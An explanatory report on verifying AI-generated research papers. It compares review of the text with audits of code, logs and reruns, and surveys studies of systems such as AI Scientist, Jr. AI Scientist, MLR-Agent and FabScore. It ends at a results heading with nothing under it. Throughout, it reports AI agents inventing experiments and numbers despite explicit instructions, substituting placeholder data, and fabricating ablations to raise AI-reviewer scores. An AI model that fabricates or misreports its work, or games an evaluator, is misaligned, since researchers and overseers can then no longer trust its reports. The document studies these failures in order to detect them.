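# Checking AI-generated research: reviewing the paper versus rerunning the work

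## How AI systems produce research papers, and two ways to check them

An AI research system is software built on language models that takes an idea or an assigned question and produces a research paper with little or no human help. Most of these systems study machine learning itself, because a hypothesis in that field can be turned into a program that produces a test score within hours. In early 2026, one system wrote 166 papers in a little over seventeen days. A few AI-written papers have passed peer review, but people who examined the code behind others have sometimes found results that no experiment produced.

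A reader can check whether an AI-generated paper is correct by reviewing the text alone or by comparing it with the project's code, data and records. How much either method can find depends on how the system produced the paper, especially what it recorded and what it left out of the paper.

### The systems

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery. The user gives the system, now known as AI Scientist v1, a broad direction and a small working program called the template, and it produces papers that its makers say cost less than $15 each. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues removed the need for a template. This version starts from a description of a topic, writes its own code and tries many versions of an experiment in parallel. Sakana AI, the company behind both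 versions, says an article in *Nature* now covers the two together.

Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a person's idea instead. It is designed to return a report and a code repository, either without interruption or with pauses for human feedback. Its components are language models, each with its own instructions and a job title such as "PhD", "Postdoc" or "ML Engineer".

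In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built MLR-Agent, a deliberately simple system for testing models on 201 research tasks drawn from workshops at three large machine learning conferences. Language models write the idea, the proposal and the paper, while the experiments are done by Claude Code, a general coding agent. Such an agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the output and continue from there. The coding agents of 2026 work on the same principle, and a user can ask one directly for an experiment and a write-up, without a research pipeline. Which records survive then depends on the user's setup.

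FARS (Fully Automated Research System) produced the 166 papers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) gave it nine starting topics and ran it for 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper. The run began on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of the system's output. FARS committed its hypotheses, plans, code, logs and drafts to a public repository as it worked, so outsiders can inspect these as well as the papers.

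### From idea to paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the workflow of most AI systems that produce research papers into four stages: hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. A finer division is useful here because there are several points after which the reader can no longer see some of the material.

A system generates more ideas than it turns into papers. In AI Scientist v1, a language model proposes ideas one after another, each with a description, an experiment plan and its own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas too close to published work. In one test on diffusion models, a type of generative model, v1 running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 51 ideas, judged 49 of them novel and completed 38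 papers, each on a single idea. With GPT-4o, it produced 51 ideas and completed 16 papers.

The system then plans its experiments. In v1, Aider, an open-source coding assistant, lists the experiments to run. FARS turns the plan into a structured file that divides the experiments into five categories (environment setup, baselines, main experiments, an evaluation of whether the evidence justifies continuing, and further analysis) and breaks each experiment into ordered steps. Papers don't normally include such a file, but a checker can use it because it records what the system planned to measure before there were any results.

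Then the system writes code and runs it. In v1, Aider edits the template and the system runs the program. If the program returns an error or times out, the system reports this to Aider, which can try again up to four times. After each experiment, Aider receives the results, writes notes on them in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. This process produces two records: the programs' output (scores, error messages and result files) and the model's prose about that output.

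V2 keeps a fuller record of its attempts, which it arranges in a tree. Yamada and colleagues define each attempt, or node, as holding the script, the plan behind it, any error trace, the running time, the performance figures, the plots and comments from two models. The system labels a node "buggy" if its code crashes or a vision model finds its plots unclear or misleading, and it may return later to repair the node.

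Choosing among results is probably the step that leaves the least trace in the paper. In v2, a language model compares the working nodes by their performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots, and the best node becomes the starting point of the next stage. The system also repeats the chosen experiment with other random seeds (the starting numbers that control randomness in training) to get a mean and a standard deviation. In Agent Laboratory, a language model scores each program from 0 to 1 for how closely its code and output match the plan, and the system keeps a pool of the highest scorers. If the rejected versions are kept at all, they are in the logs. V1 was less selective. The one paper that Lu and colleagues examine closely contains results from every experiment in the run, which they call unusual for a paper, and refers to some of them by log labels such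 as "Run 2".

People can also make their own selection from what a system produces. For a workshop submission, Yamada and colleagues had v2 generate about forty ideas, picked three, ran the whole pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They disclose this in their article. But each manuscript came from a single run and nobody edited it afterwards, so the process gave no reason for the text the workshop's reviewers read to mention the discarded runs.

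For the write-up, v1 passes the journal notes and plots to Aider, which fills in a blank conference template section by section and is told to use only real results and citations. In MLR-Agent, the writing model receives the figures, a log of the commands and a report on the experiments. In FARS, an analysis agent first draws up a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it, and later checks compare the numbers in the draft with those files. Without such a step, the draft can be no more accurate than the notes, and the model may make up details that the notes lack. The v1 paper that Lu and colleagues examined listed V100 graphics processors as its hardware, although the machines had H100s and the system had no way to detect which it was using.

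Many pipelines end with an AI reviewer. The one in v1 is a GPT-4o agent that reads the text of the paper's PDF and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It does not receive the code or the logs. In Agent Laboratory, a model's scores also guide how the system writes the report, according to *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later paper that builds on the system. A system designed this way revises its text toward whatever the model scores highly.

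### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

AI reviewers have also judged papers from outside their own pipeline. Agents4Science, an online conference on 22 October 2025, asked for papers with an AI as the main author and used AI for the first round of reviews. Its rules allowed people to offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the AI was to do the core work, including the coding, figures and writing.

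*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored each of the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors had to state how much of each stage the AI had done. They put its share at 95% or more at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Automated checks looked for references that do not exist and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues describe no step in which anyone ran a submission's code.

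### Manuscript review and audit

Agents4Science relied on manuscript review, in which a person or a model judges the research from the finished paper alone. An audit checks the paper against the project's artifacts, which are everything the project leaves behind besides the paper: code, data, result files and run logs. The run logs record what the system executed, in what order and with what output, including runs the paper does not mention.

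An auditor can read the code to see what the programs would do, and read the logs to see what the system actually did. The auditor can also rerun the code to see whether it gives the reported result.

A review can also be partly an audit. For FARS, Tang and colleagues collected 282 reviews of 140 papers from volunteers, using a form modelled on that of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The volunteers gave the usual ratings, but they also had each paper's code, experiment logs and raw output. Tang and colleagues required them to verify the paper's claims against these, arguing that the usual assumption of good faith does not hold for AI-generated papers.

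To see what the different checks can find, suppose an AI system writes a paper about a program that sorts customer comments into positive and negative. The abstract gives the program's accuracy as 85% on 1,000 test comments, compared with 81% for an older method.

A reviewer who has only the paper can still check its arithmetic. If the results table lists 820 of 1,000 comments as correctly sorted, either the accuracy is 82% or the table is wrong. The reviewer can also object that the older method is a weak comparison, or that comments on a single product are weak evidence about other products. But if the table and abstract agree, there may be nothing in the text to distinguish a measured 85% from an invented one.

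An auditor who inspects the code might find that 300 of the test comments are also in the training data, so the program trained on some of the answers. The paper may well describe the two sets as separate. The auditor might also find that the code doesn't include the new method at all.

The logs could show that there were twelve versions of the program, with test accuracies from 78% to 85%, and that the paper presents the best one as if it were the only one. The other eleven would appear in neither the paper nor the final code.

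Finally, a rerun could print 76% instead of the reported 85%. The 85% may have come from different code, or from a random seed or software version that nobody recorded, and the logs may show which. Even if the rerun prints 85%, the result may still be misleading, because the script would print the same number if its training data included test comments or if it was the best of twelve versions.

When the rerun gives the reported figure, the auditor has a reproduction, which means the same result from the same code and data. A replication tests the same claim with new code or new data. Here, the auditor could rewrite the code from the paper's description of the method or collect another 1,000 comments. The program that trained on test comments would give the same figure when rerun but could easily fail on new comments.

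### The paper as the system's own account

All research papers are their authors' own accounts of the work, but in an AI research system the same software runs the experiments, takes the notes, picks the results and writes the paper, often with nobody watching. Tang and colleagues cite this as one reason for FARS's design. An agent may add experiments that nobody requested, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. These deviations are hard to detect afterwards because the agent also reports the work. FARS therefore uses a separate control program to set the order of the experiments and check that the outputs are complete.

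An AI-generated paper can be accurate in some places and wrong in others. Lu and colleagues compared the main results table of their v1 paper with the experiment logs, and the numbers matched exactly. Yet the text described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as a "3.3% improvement", on a measure where lower is better. A careful reader can catch that error from the paper alone. Another error was in the code. The method was supposed to enlarge the input to a branch of the network that handles local detail, but that branch used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged input, so its input was effectively no larger. The AI reviewer only asked for more detail about that step.

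A rerun does not depend on the AI system's account of its work. The auditor runs the code on a machine they control, and the result would be the same if the paper and notes were worded differently. But the code still comes from the system. If a line in the script prints 85% without evaluating anything, the rerun prints 85% too, which is one reason to read the code before trusting its output. For logs, it matters who wrote them. If the surrounding software captured each program's output automatically, the model did not choose the wording of the record. A summary file that the model wrote afterwards is part of its own account, even if it is in a folder named "logs".

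## What reviewers of the finished paper catch and miss

### The workshop paper by AI Scientist-v2

The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers it had generated to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one passed review. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning, and it received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some of these might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. They gave the successful paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the acceptance threshold.

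The paper was not published because the developers and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper that passed, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, the last step at which they could have rejected it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, report that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it. The workshop was fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. The developers also reviewed the three papers by the main conference's standards and found none good enough.

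The successful paper is about whether a neural network that has learned some parts can cope with new combinations of them. The system added a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one input step to the next. It tested this on made-up arithmetic expressions with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made training worse.

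The reviewers liked the clear account of an idea that failed. They wanted a better reason for expecting the penalty to work, tests on other kinds of network, and tasks beyond synthetic arithmetic. These are sensible requests, and a reader can make all of them without seeing the code. Two of the three reviewers let the developers print their reviews. One of the two chose a confidence rating that, on the workshop's form, means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

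The developers then checked the text and the code themselves. Some of the errors they found were visible in the paper. It cited a general textbook for the LSTM instead of the people who invented it. One caption described a curve incorrectly. Another figure showed a version of the network with an attention mechanism clearly outperforming the plain LSTM, which contradicted the paper's claim. A careful reviewer could have caught each of these errors, but neither printed review mentions them.

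Other problems could not be found by reading the paper alone. Its description of the penalty implied that it acted on the LSTM's hidden state, the network's running memory of the sequence. In the code, the penalty acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it. One of the printed reviews summarises the method as a penalty on the hidden state, so that reviewer was assessing a method that the system had not run.

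The code also showed an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, which matters a great deal in a paper about coping with new expressions. The developers also doubted the 100% accuracy that the paper reports for the version with attention. They ran further tests and found that the score was high mostly because the task was simple, and that it fell sharply when they made the task harder.

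The developers had already looked at this code once, when they chose which papers to submit. Lu and colleagues list three criteria for that choice: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. Either the developers missed the overlap then, or they did not count it against the paper. Even afterwards, they called the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for a workshop.

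Two other systems had papers accepted in the same year, with more human help. Zochi, built by the company Intology, had a paper accepted in 2025 by ACL, a leading conference on language processing and the most selective of the three venues. But Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, count Zochi's output among AI-generated papers that people edited afterwards. Carl, built by the company Autoscience, got into the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025. Sakana AI describes papers in that track by another group's unnamed system, probably Carl. People wrote the related work section of those papers, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway.

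Acceptance is evidence that some reviewers found a paper worth presenting at a particular venue, after any selection and editing by people. It is weak evidence that the experiments took place as described. The AI Scientist-v2 case is unusually informative because the developers published a list of what they found in the code, which most accepted papers lack.

### Testing a paper with nothing but the paper

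A reader can still learn quite a lot from the paper alone. Some errors make two parts of a paper contradict each other, as the figure and text did in the workshop paper. Others produce a number that could not have come from the data the paper describes, which a reader can detect with simple arithmetic.

The best-known test of this kind is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their mean answer as 3.47. The mean is the total divided by 20, and the total has to be a whole number. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible. Perhaps someone mistyped the mean, or one person skipped the question and the true sample was 19, or somebody made the number up. GRIM can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that something in the paper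 is wrong.

The mean of *n* whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/*n*, and the GRIM test checks whether a reported mean meets this condition. With 20 answers, the possible means are 0.05 apart, so a two-decimal mean invented at random has a one in five chance of passing. With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test cannot detect invented means. Brown and Heathers (2016), who introduced the test in *The GRIM Test*, found 71 psychology articles with samples small enough to check. In 36 of these, at least one mean was impossible, and 16 had more than one.

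The same arithmetic applies to machine learning. A program's accuracy on 1,000 test comments must be a multiple of 0.1%, so a single run can't give 85.37%. The average of three runs can, because 2,561 correct answers out of 3,000 is 85.37% after rounding. To use this check, a reader needs to know the size of the test set and the number of runs averaged, and papers don't always give both.

Psychologists also automated a similar check with statcheck, a program that searches an article for statistical results in the field's standard format, which includes a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). The program recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers and flags any mismatch. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, ran it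 on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals, covering 1985 to 2013. About half of the articles that used such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight had an error that might have changed the conclusion. Machine learning papers seldom report results in this format, so statcheck could check few results in most AI-generated papers.

Both tests catch careless errors more easily than made-up results. A typing error can make a paper fail them, but a model that invents a whole table may well produce one in which the totals add up, the percentages are possible and the best method wins by a believable margin.

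The remaining checks require a reader who knows the field. They may notice that an obvious competitor is missing from the baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat), or recognise an idea from earlier work that the system's database search missed.

### Experiments that nobody ran

Jr. AI Scientist, which Miyai and colleagues built at the University of Tokyo, shows how a paper can report an experiment that was never run. The system starts from a published paper and its code. It lists the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement, edits the code until the new version scores better than the original, and writes up the result. Miyai and colleagues applied it to three published papers, two on recognising images that belong to none of the known categories and one on detecting which texts a language model was trained on. They generated six papers from each, chose the best of each six,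 and checked those three against their code and result files.

They found no invented references and no method that leaked test data. Some citations were irrelevant, some descriptions were vague, and the text reported findings that its figures did not show. One paper described a step that was only an option in the code and was never used in the experiments. At least two of the three papers described additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. These invented experiments were in the supporting analysis rather than the main results, where people look hardest.

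An earlier stage of the project suggests one way this happens. The system revises each draft in response to comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer said that a paper needed more thorough ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much each contributes), the model that writes the paper often made some up. The review score then rose. To the reviewer, the invented studies looked like the evidence needed to answer a fair criticism.

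Miyai and colleagues tried two ways to stop the writing model from inventing experiments. They told it in capital letters not to invent data or results, and they gave it a structured summary of every experiment, with a detailed description of the settings and the outcome. The summary mattered more, because without enough correct information about the real experiments, the model still tended to invent some despite the instruction. Even with both measures in place, the finished papers contained invented experiments.

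Review scores were a poor guide to how much of a draft was invented. Miyai and colleagues rated all 18 papers with DeepReviewer, a model that other researchers had trained to review papers as human experts do. From one set of six, they had chosen a paper that scored 6, although others in the set scored 6.25 and 6.50. When they read the higher-scoring papers, they found more invented numbers and claims than in the one they had chosen. Choosing by review score alone can therefore pick a worse draft, though one set of papers doesn't show that drafts with more inventions usually score higher.

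An error can make a score worthless even when the score was actually measured. While working on one of the image papers, the system repeatedly found improvements by adjusting the scores within each batch, the group of images that a program processes together. Test programs in this field conventionally process batches of known categories before batches of unknown ones, so each batch contains only one kind. An adjustment based on the whole batch therefore uses information that the method is not supposed to have. According to Miyai and colleagues, an expert who saw the code would recognise the mistake at once. A reader of the paper would see a higher score, and would suspect a problem only if they knew both the convention and the exact form of the adjustment.

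Miyai and colleagues conclude that current AI reviewers cannot detect when a paper's account differs from the actual results, because they see only the paper. A human reviewer who has only the PDF has the same limitation, but could catch an invented ablation if it is implausible or contradicts another table.

### How well AI reviewers have done in tests

Developers have usually tested AI reviewers by asking whether they agree with a conference's decisions. For the reviewer built into The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues had a model write five reviews of each paper and combine them into a decision. They compared these decisions with ICLR's using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A coin toss would score about 50%. The AI reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on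 papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS.

Human reviewers and the AI reviewer make different kinds of errors, which the totals don't show. Human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected and turned away 52% of those they should have accepted. On the 2025 papers, the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and turned away 17% of the accepted ones. This leniency makes it a poor filter for a system that can write dozens of papers a week.

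Conference decisions are also an unreliable standard. At NeurIPS in 2014 and again in 2021, two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions, and each time one committee rejected roughly half of what the other accepted. Even perfect agreement with a committee's decisions would not show that a reviewer can find errors, because a model that predicts those decisions is scored as correct even when both it and the committee missed a fault in the code.

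In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, all with public reviews, and had three models review the versions that the human reviewers had seen. They divided the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence.

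GPT-5.2 did best, with an average of 60.0% of its criticisms meeting all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, were statistically level with that reviewer. All three models were wrong more often than the top human reviewer but made up for it by raising more important points. The scientists judged 92.3% of that reviewer's criticisms correct, against 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

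The scientists complained most often that a model treated normal practice in a field as a flaw. In one case, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to repeat the analysis, although research groups at CERN keep such material internal. The models also flagged material as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper explains the correction and gives an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute this second kind of error to the length of the material, because a model that can't hold all of it summarises what it has read and loses details.

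Adding more AI reviewers helped less than one might expect. Together, the three models commented on the same parts of the paper as the human reviewers in 83.0% of cases, but made the same criticism in only 46.3%. The models also repeated each other more often than the human reviewers did. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point about the same thing, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. But about a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

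Besides the paper, the models in the study could open the supplementary files and the submitted code, which 74% of the papers had, and could run commands. In 28 comments, the scientists praised a model for inspecting the code, and some of those inspections found bugs, leaked data or a mismatch between the described method and the code. This report counts those inspections as partial audits. The study therefore doesn't show how well the same models would do with only a PDF. It also looked at research done by humans in the natural sciences, where wholly invented experiments are presumably rare.

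No one knew in advance how many errors the 82 papers contained, so the study can't give a detection rate. Measuring one requires papers with known errors. Such a test should report both recall, the share of the real errors that the reviewer flags, and precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that are right. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags every sentence would have perfect recall but very low precision.

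Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, SPOT, for their paper *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It contains 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags were right. The other models scored close to zero. When the researchers ran a model eight times, it rarely found the same errors again. The 6.1% figure may be somewhat too low, since a flag counted as right only if it matched a listed error, and a paper can have faults that nobody has reported. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. SPOT still measures whether a reviewer notices that something is wrong more directly than any acceptance test does.

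Kim and colleagues also turned their study into a benchmark and ran more recent models on it. GPT-5.4 raised only 26.6% of the criticisms that the scientists had found correct, important and well supported in the human reviews, with a precision of 93.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0%, with a precision of 71.5%. These recall figures measure agreement with good human reviewers rather than the discovery of known errors, so they aren't directly comparable with SPOT's. But they suggest that few objections from a current AI reviewer are weak evidence that a paper has few problems.

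### Good scores without any experiments

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers are fair to human authors, but their design also shows how AI reviewers treat papers whose experiments were never run. They collected 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write 100 more from the same keywords. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the system planned experiments and a model predicted the results. The system then wrote them up in the normal way, using the official ICLR template.

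A second system, based on the model DeepSeek-R1, reviewed all 200. It simulated three reviewers, a reply from the authors, revised reviews and a meta-review, and it accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. In a trial on 100 human papers from ICLR 2025, its decisions had matched the real ones 73.7% of the time. In the main test, it accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. When Li and colleagues compared papers on the same keywords, the AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human one in 26%.

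Li and colleagues then had a model revise the text of the rejected papers in response to the reviews, and resubmitted them. After two rounds of revision, the reviewing system had accepted every one of the AI-written papers, even though no experiments had been run. When Li and colleagues checked whether the first revisions had dealt with the reviewers' objections, they set aside 56 that could not be met by editing the text. They found a real improvement in just under half of the other 174, so the revisions did make the papers better written.

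Part of the reviewing system's preference seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had a model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. Once it had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94, a small change but enough to move some papers across the threshold. Human-written papers about risks, bias or limitations also tended to get lower scores when their abstracts used more negative words.

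Human judges did not share the AI reviewers' preference for the AI-written papers. Li and colleagues asked them to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. The judges chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. This is weak evidence about AI-written papers in general, because the sample was small and selected for the AI reviewers' strongest preferences. It shows that the human judges and AI reviewers disagreed about merit, but not that the judges could tell that the results were predictions.

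In a simulation by Li and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers, even though every result in those papers was a model's guess. This acceptance rate is more informative here than the reviewers' preference for AI-written papers. It depends on a fixed threshold and mainly one reviewing model, although the preference also appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues similarly report that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately unsound papers in some of the settings tested.

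AI reviewers can also give AI-generated papers low scores. Miyai and colleagues had DeepReviewer score three public papers by AI Scientist-v2, and the highest score was 3.25 out of 10. These are probably the three workshop submissions, in which case DeepReviewer rated all of them far below the 6.33 that human reviewers gave the successful one. A score therefore depends heavily on which model gives it. A reader also cannot tell from a score whether the experiments took place. AI reviewers at Agents4Science missed fabrications that a later comparison with the code exposed, and when Luo and colleagues gave an automated auditor only the paper, it scored close to chance.

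### Judgements that need a reader

Miyai and colleagues also submitted papers from an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist to Agents4Science, which rejected them. The AI reviewers found the work technically sound and clearly presented, with comprehensive ablation studies. But they objected that the improvements were small, the ideas were modest extensions of existing work, the papers compared their methods only with the original one, and the papers gave little theoretical reason why the changes should work. Miyai and colleagues accepted all four criticisms. On the last, they explained that the system edits code until the score goes up and cannot test why a change helps, so some of its successes may be luck that would not carry over to other data.

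Rerunning the work would not have led to any of those objections. Even if the paper matches its code and logs and an auditor reproduces the reported score exactly, the improvement is still small, the idea is still modest and the comparisons are still missing. A rerun also would not have led to the question that human reviewers asked about the AI Scientist-v2 paper, which was why anyone should expect the penalty to help. The answer is an argument, and judging it takes someone who understands the problem.

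The praise for the ablation studies is harder to interpret, because invented ablation studies had raised review scores during the same system's development. Miyai and colleagues don't say whether any ablation studies in the submitted papers were invented, and the reviewers could not have known.

Peer review was never meant to settle such questions, because it assumes good faith, which Tang and colleagues reject as an assumption for AI-generated papers. Reviewers have reason to trust human authors, who have reputations to lose and usually have colleagues who saw the work. Neither reason applies to an AI research system unless a person has checked its output and is prepared to answer for it.

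Checking takes time that reviewers rarely have. One scientist in the study by Kim and colleagues was impressed that a model had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it would take too long. Yamada and colleagues, who had good reason to examine three short workshop papers closely, also describe verifying AI output as time-intensive.

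## Comparing the paper with its code and rerunning the experiments

In early 2025, people compared AI-generated papers with their code by hand, a few papers at a time. Researchers now use coding agents for much of this work, which can check thousands of numbers but also make mistakes.

### Early checks by hand

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran what they believed was the first thorough independent test of AI Scientist v1. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They gave it a simple recommender program, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings and two ideas, to which it added ten of its own. Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not get its code to work. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or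 invented numbers.

One of the seven was about e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing programs. In the ordinary version, k-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into k parts, train the program k times, each time leaving out a different part for testing, and average the scores. E-fold cross-validation is meant to save energy by using fewer parts when fewer are enough for a reliable estimate. The system planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code used 2 every time. The system also never reran the ordinary version for comparison.

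The results made e-fold look better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because e-fold can only save energy. A reader who knew the method could have doubted the result from the paper alone, but would have needed the code to see what went wrong. The system had five rounds to edit the code. It added 818 characters in the first, and the code's length did not change after that.

Other errors were visible without the code. One paper presented an energy-saving method that cut training time from 116 to 115 seconds and increased memory use.

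A reviewer can reject a paper without noticing that its results are wrong. AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It fairly criticized the experiments for using a single small dataset, but missed the errors that Beel and colleagues considered serious.

V1 is fairly easy to check by hand because it edits a program that the user supplied. The original program had 6,260 characters, and the system added about 800 on average over the five rounds, so a checker who compares the two versions has little new code to read. Systems that write their programs from scratch leave the checker no original to compare against.

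In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan describes eight new experiments run at the University of Siegen, where Beel also works. Three failed, and the system wrote papers about the other five. This failure rate comes from a second small sample and does not correct the earlier five in twelve. Papoyan read all five papers and compared the numbers in their abstracts with those in their tables. The resulting criticisms include thin accounts of earlier work, unexplained settings and a lack of statistical tests, and any reader of the PDFs could have made them.

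### When the experiment fails and the paper goes ahead

When an experiment failed in these tests, v1 produced no paper. A general coding agent has more freedom and can make up the data after a failure. Chen and colleagues examined ten research tasks that Claude Code had carried out for MLR-Agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks, all carried out by one agent.

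Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the papers with access to the code. Ten human experts also reviewed the papers, two to a paper, and relied mainly on the text. They still caught some of the fabrications. One pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5 on a certain test, while the paper reported 0.65. The models found more fabrications because they could inspect the code and the record of its execution.

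For one paper, a human reviewer thought that the R² scores, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, were unrealistic. The model judges also found that the results were not valid, by reading the code. Chen and colleagues then read the agent's logs and found that it had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. The agent did this kind of thing even when explicitly told not to, much as Jr. AI Scientist did.

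The two judges disagreed even with access to the code. On the ten papers that MLR-Agent wrote with the model o4-mini, Gemini's soundness scores averaged 2.0 out of 10 and Claude's averaged 5.6. On ten papers that AI Scientist-v2 wrote for the same tasks, Gemini's scores averaged 5.0 and Claude's averaged 2.4.

Chen and colleagues got more usable answers when they asked the models to identify particular problems and give evidence, which people then checked. They looked for invented results, methods that the code did not implement, false citations and mathematical errors. Invented results and unimplemented methods each appeared in more than half of the tasks for both systems. Nearly all AI Scientist-v2 papers had both problems.

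### How FabScore checks a number

The same first author, Hui Chen, later led the work on *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), which applies this approach to individual numbers. For each reported result, a coding agent searches the project's files for evidence for or against it. The preprint has no date, but Google Research lists the work as Zhao, Ng and colleagues (2026), *FabScore*. That entry has an unfinished abstract and no results, so the figures below come from the preprint.

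In this work, a fabrication is a mismatch between the paper and what its code does or produces, whether or not it was intentional. A misread file and an invented table both count.

The agent first lists the paper's claims. It includes every number in the results tables, every figure, and every numerical result in the text of the results section that isn't already in a table. It leaves out settings, such as the number of training rounds, and statements without a number, such as "our method performs better". The rates that FabScore reports therefore cover results and figures, but not the abstract or the conclusions.

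The agent next does static analysis, reading the paper, the code and any stored results without running anything. This can be enough to accept or reject a claim. If the paper describes one model and the code loads another, the agent can record a fabrication. If a results file contains the reported number and the code that produced it matches the paper, the agent can accept the claim. For a graph, the agent has to find the underlying data rather than rely on an image, which somebody could have added by hand.

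If a claim is still open, the agent turns to running the code. It looks for the code that should produce the reported number, runs the shortest useful command and compares the output with the paper. If a file the program needs is missing, the agent must first try to create it with the project's own scripts. At this stage, the agent may also settle a claim from existing files, without running anything, if they clearly belong to that claim.

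Finally, each claim gets one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored results or a rerun give enough support for the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different input data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the one the code produced |
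| No code files | The agent can find no code for the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide |

The "unverifiable" claims are those that received either of the last two verdicts. Missing code is never enough for a verdict of fabrication, which requires something in the files that contradicts the paper.

FabScore gives each claim only one verdict, even when the claim is wrong in several ways. Data faults take precedence over experiment faults, and experiment faults over result faults, following the order in which an experiment runs. Suppose a paper reports 85% accuracy on real customer comments, but the code makes up the comments, the script prints a fixed score without testing anything, and a stored file gives 82%. The agent records only a data fabrication, so the totals leave out the other two faults.

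### Results for 144 papers

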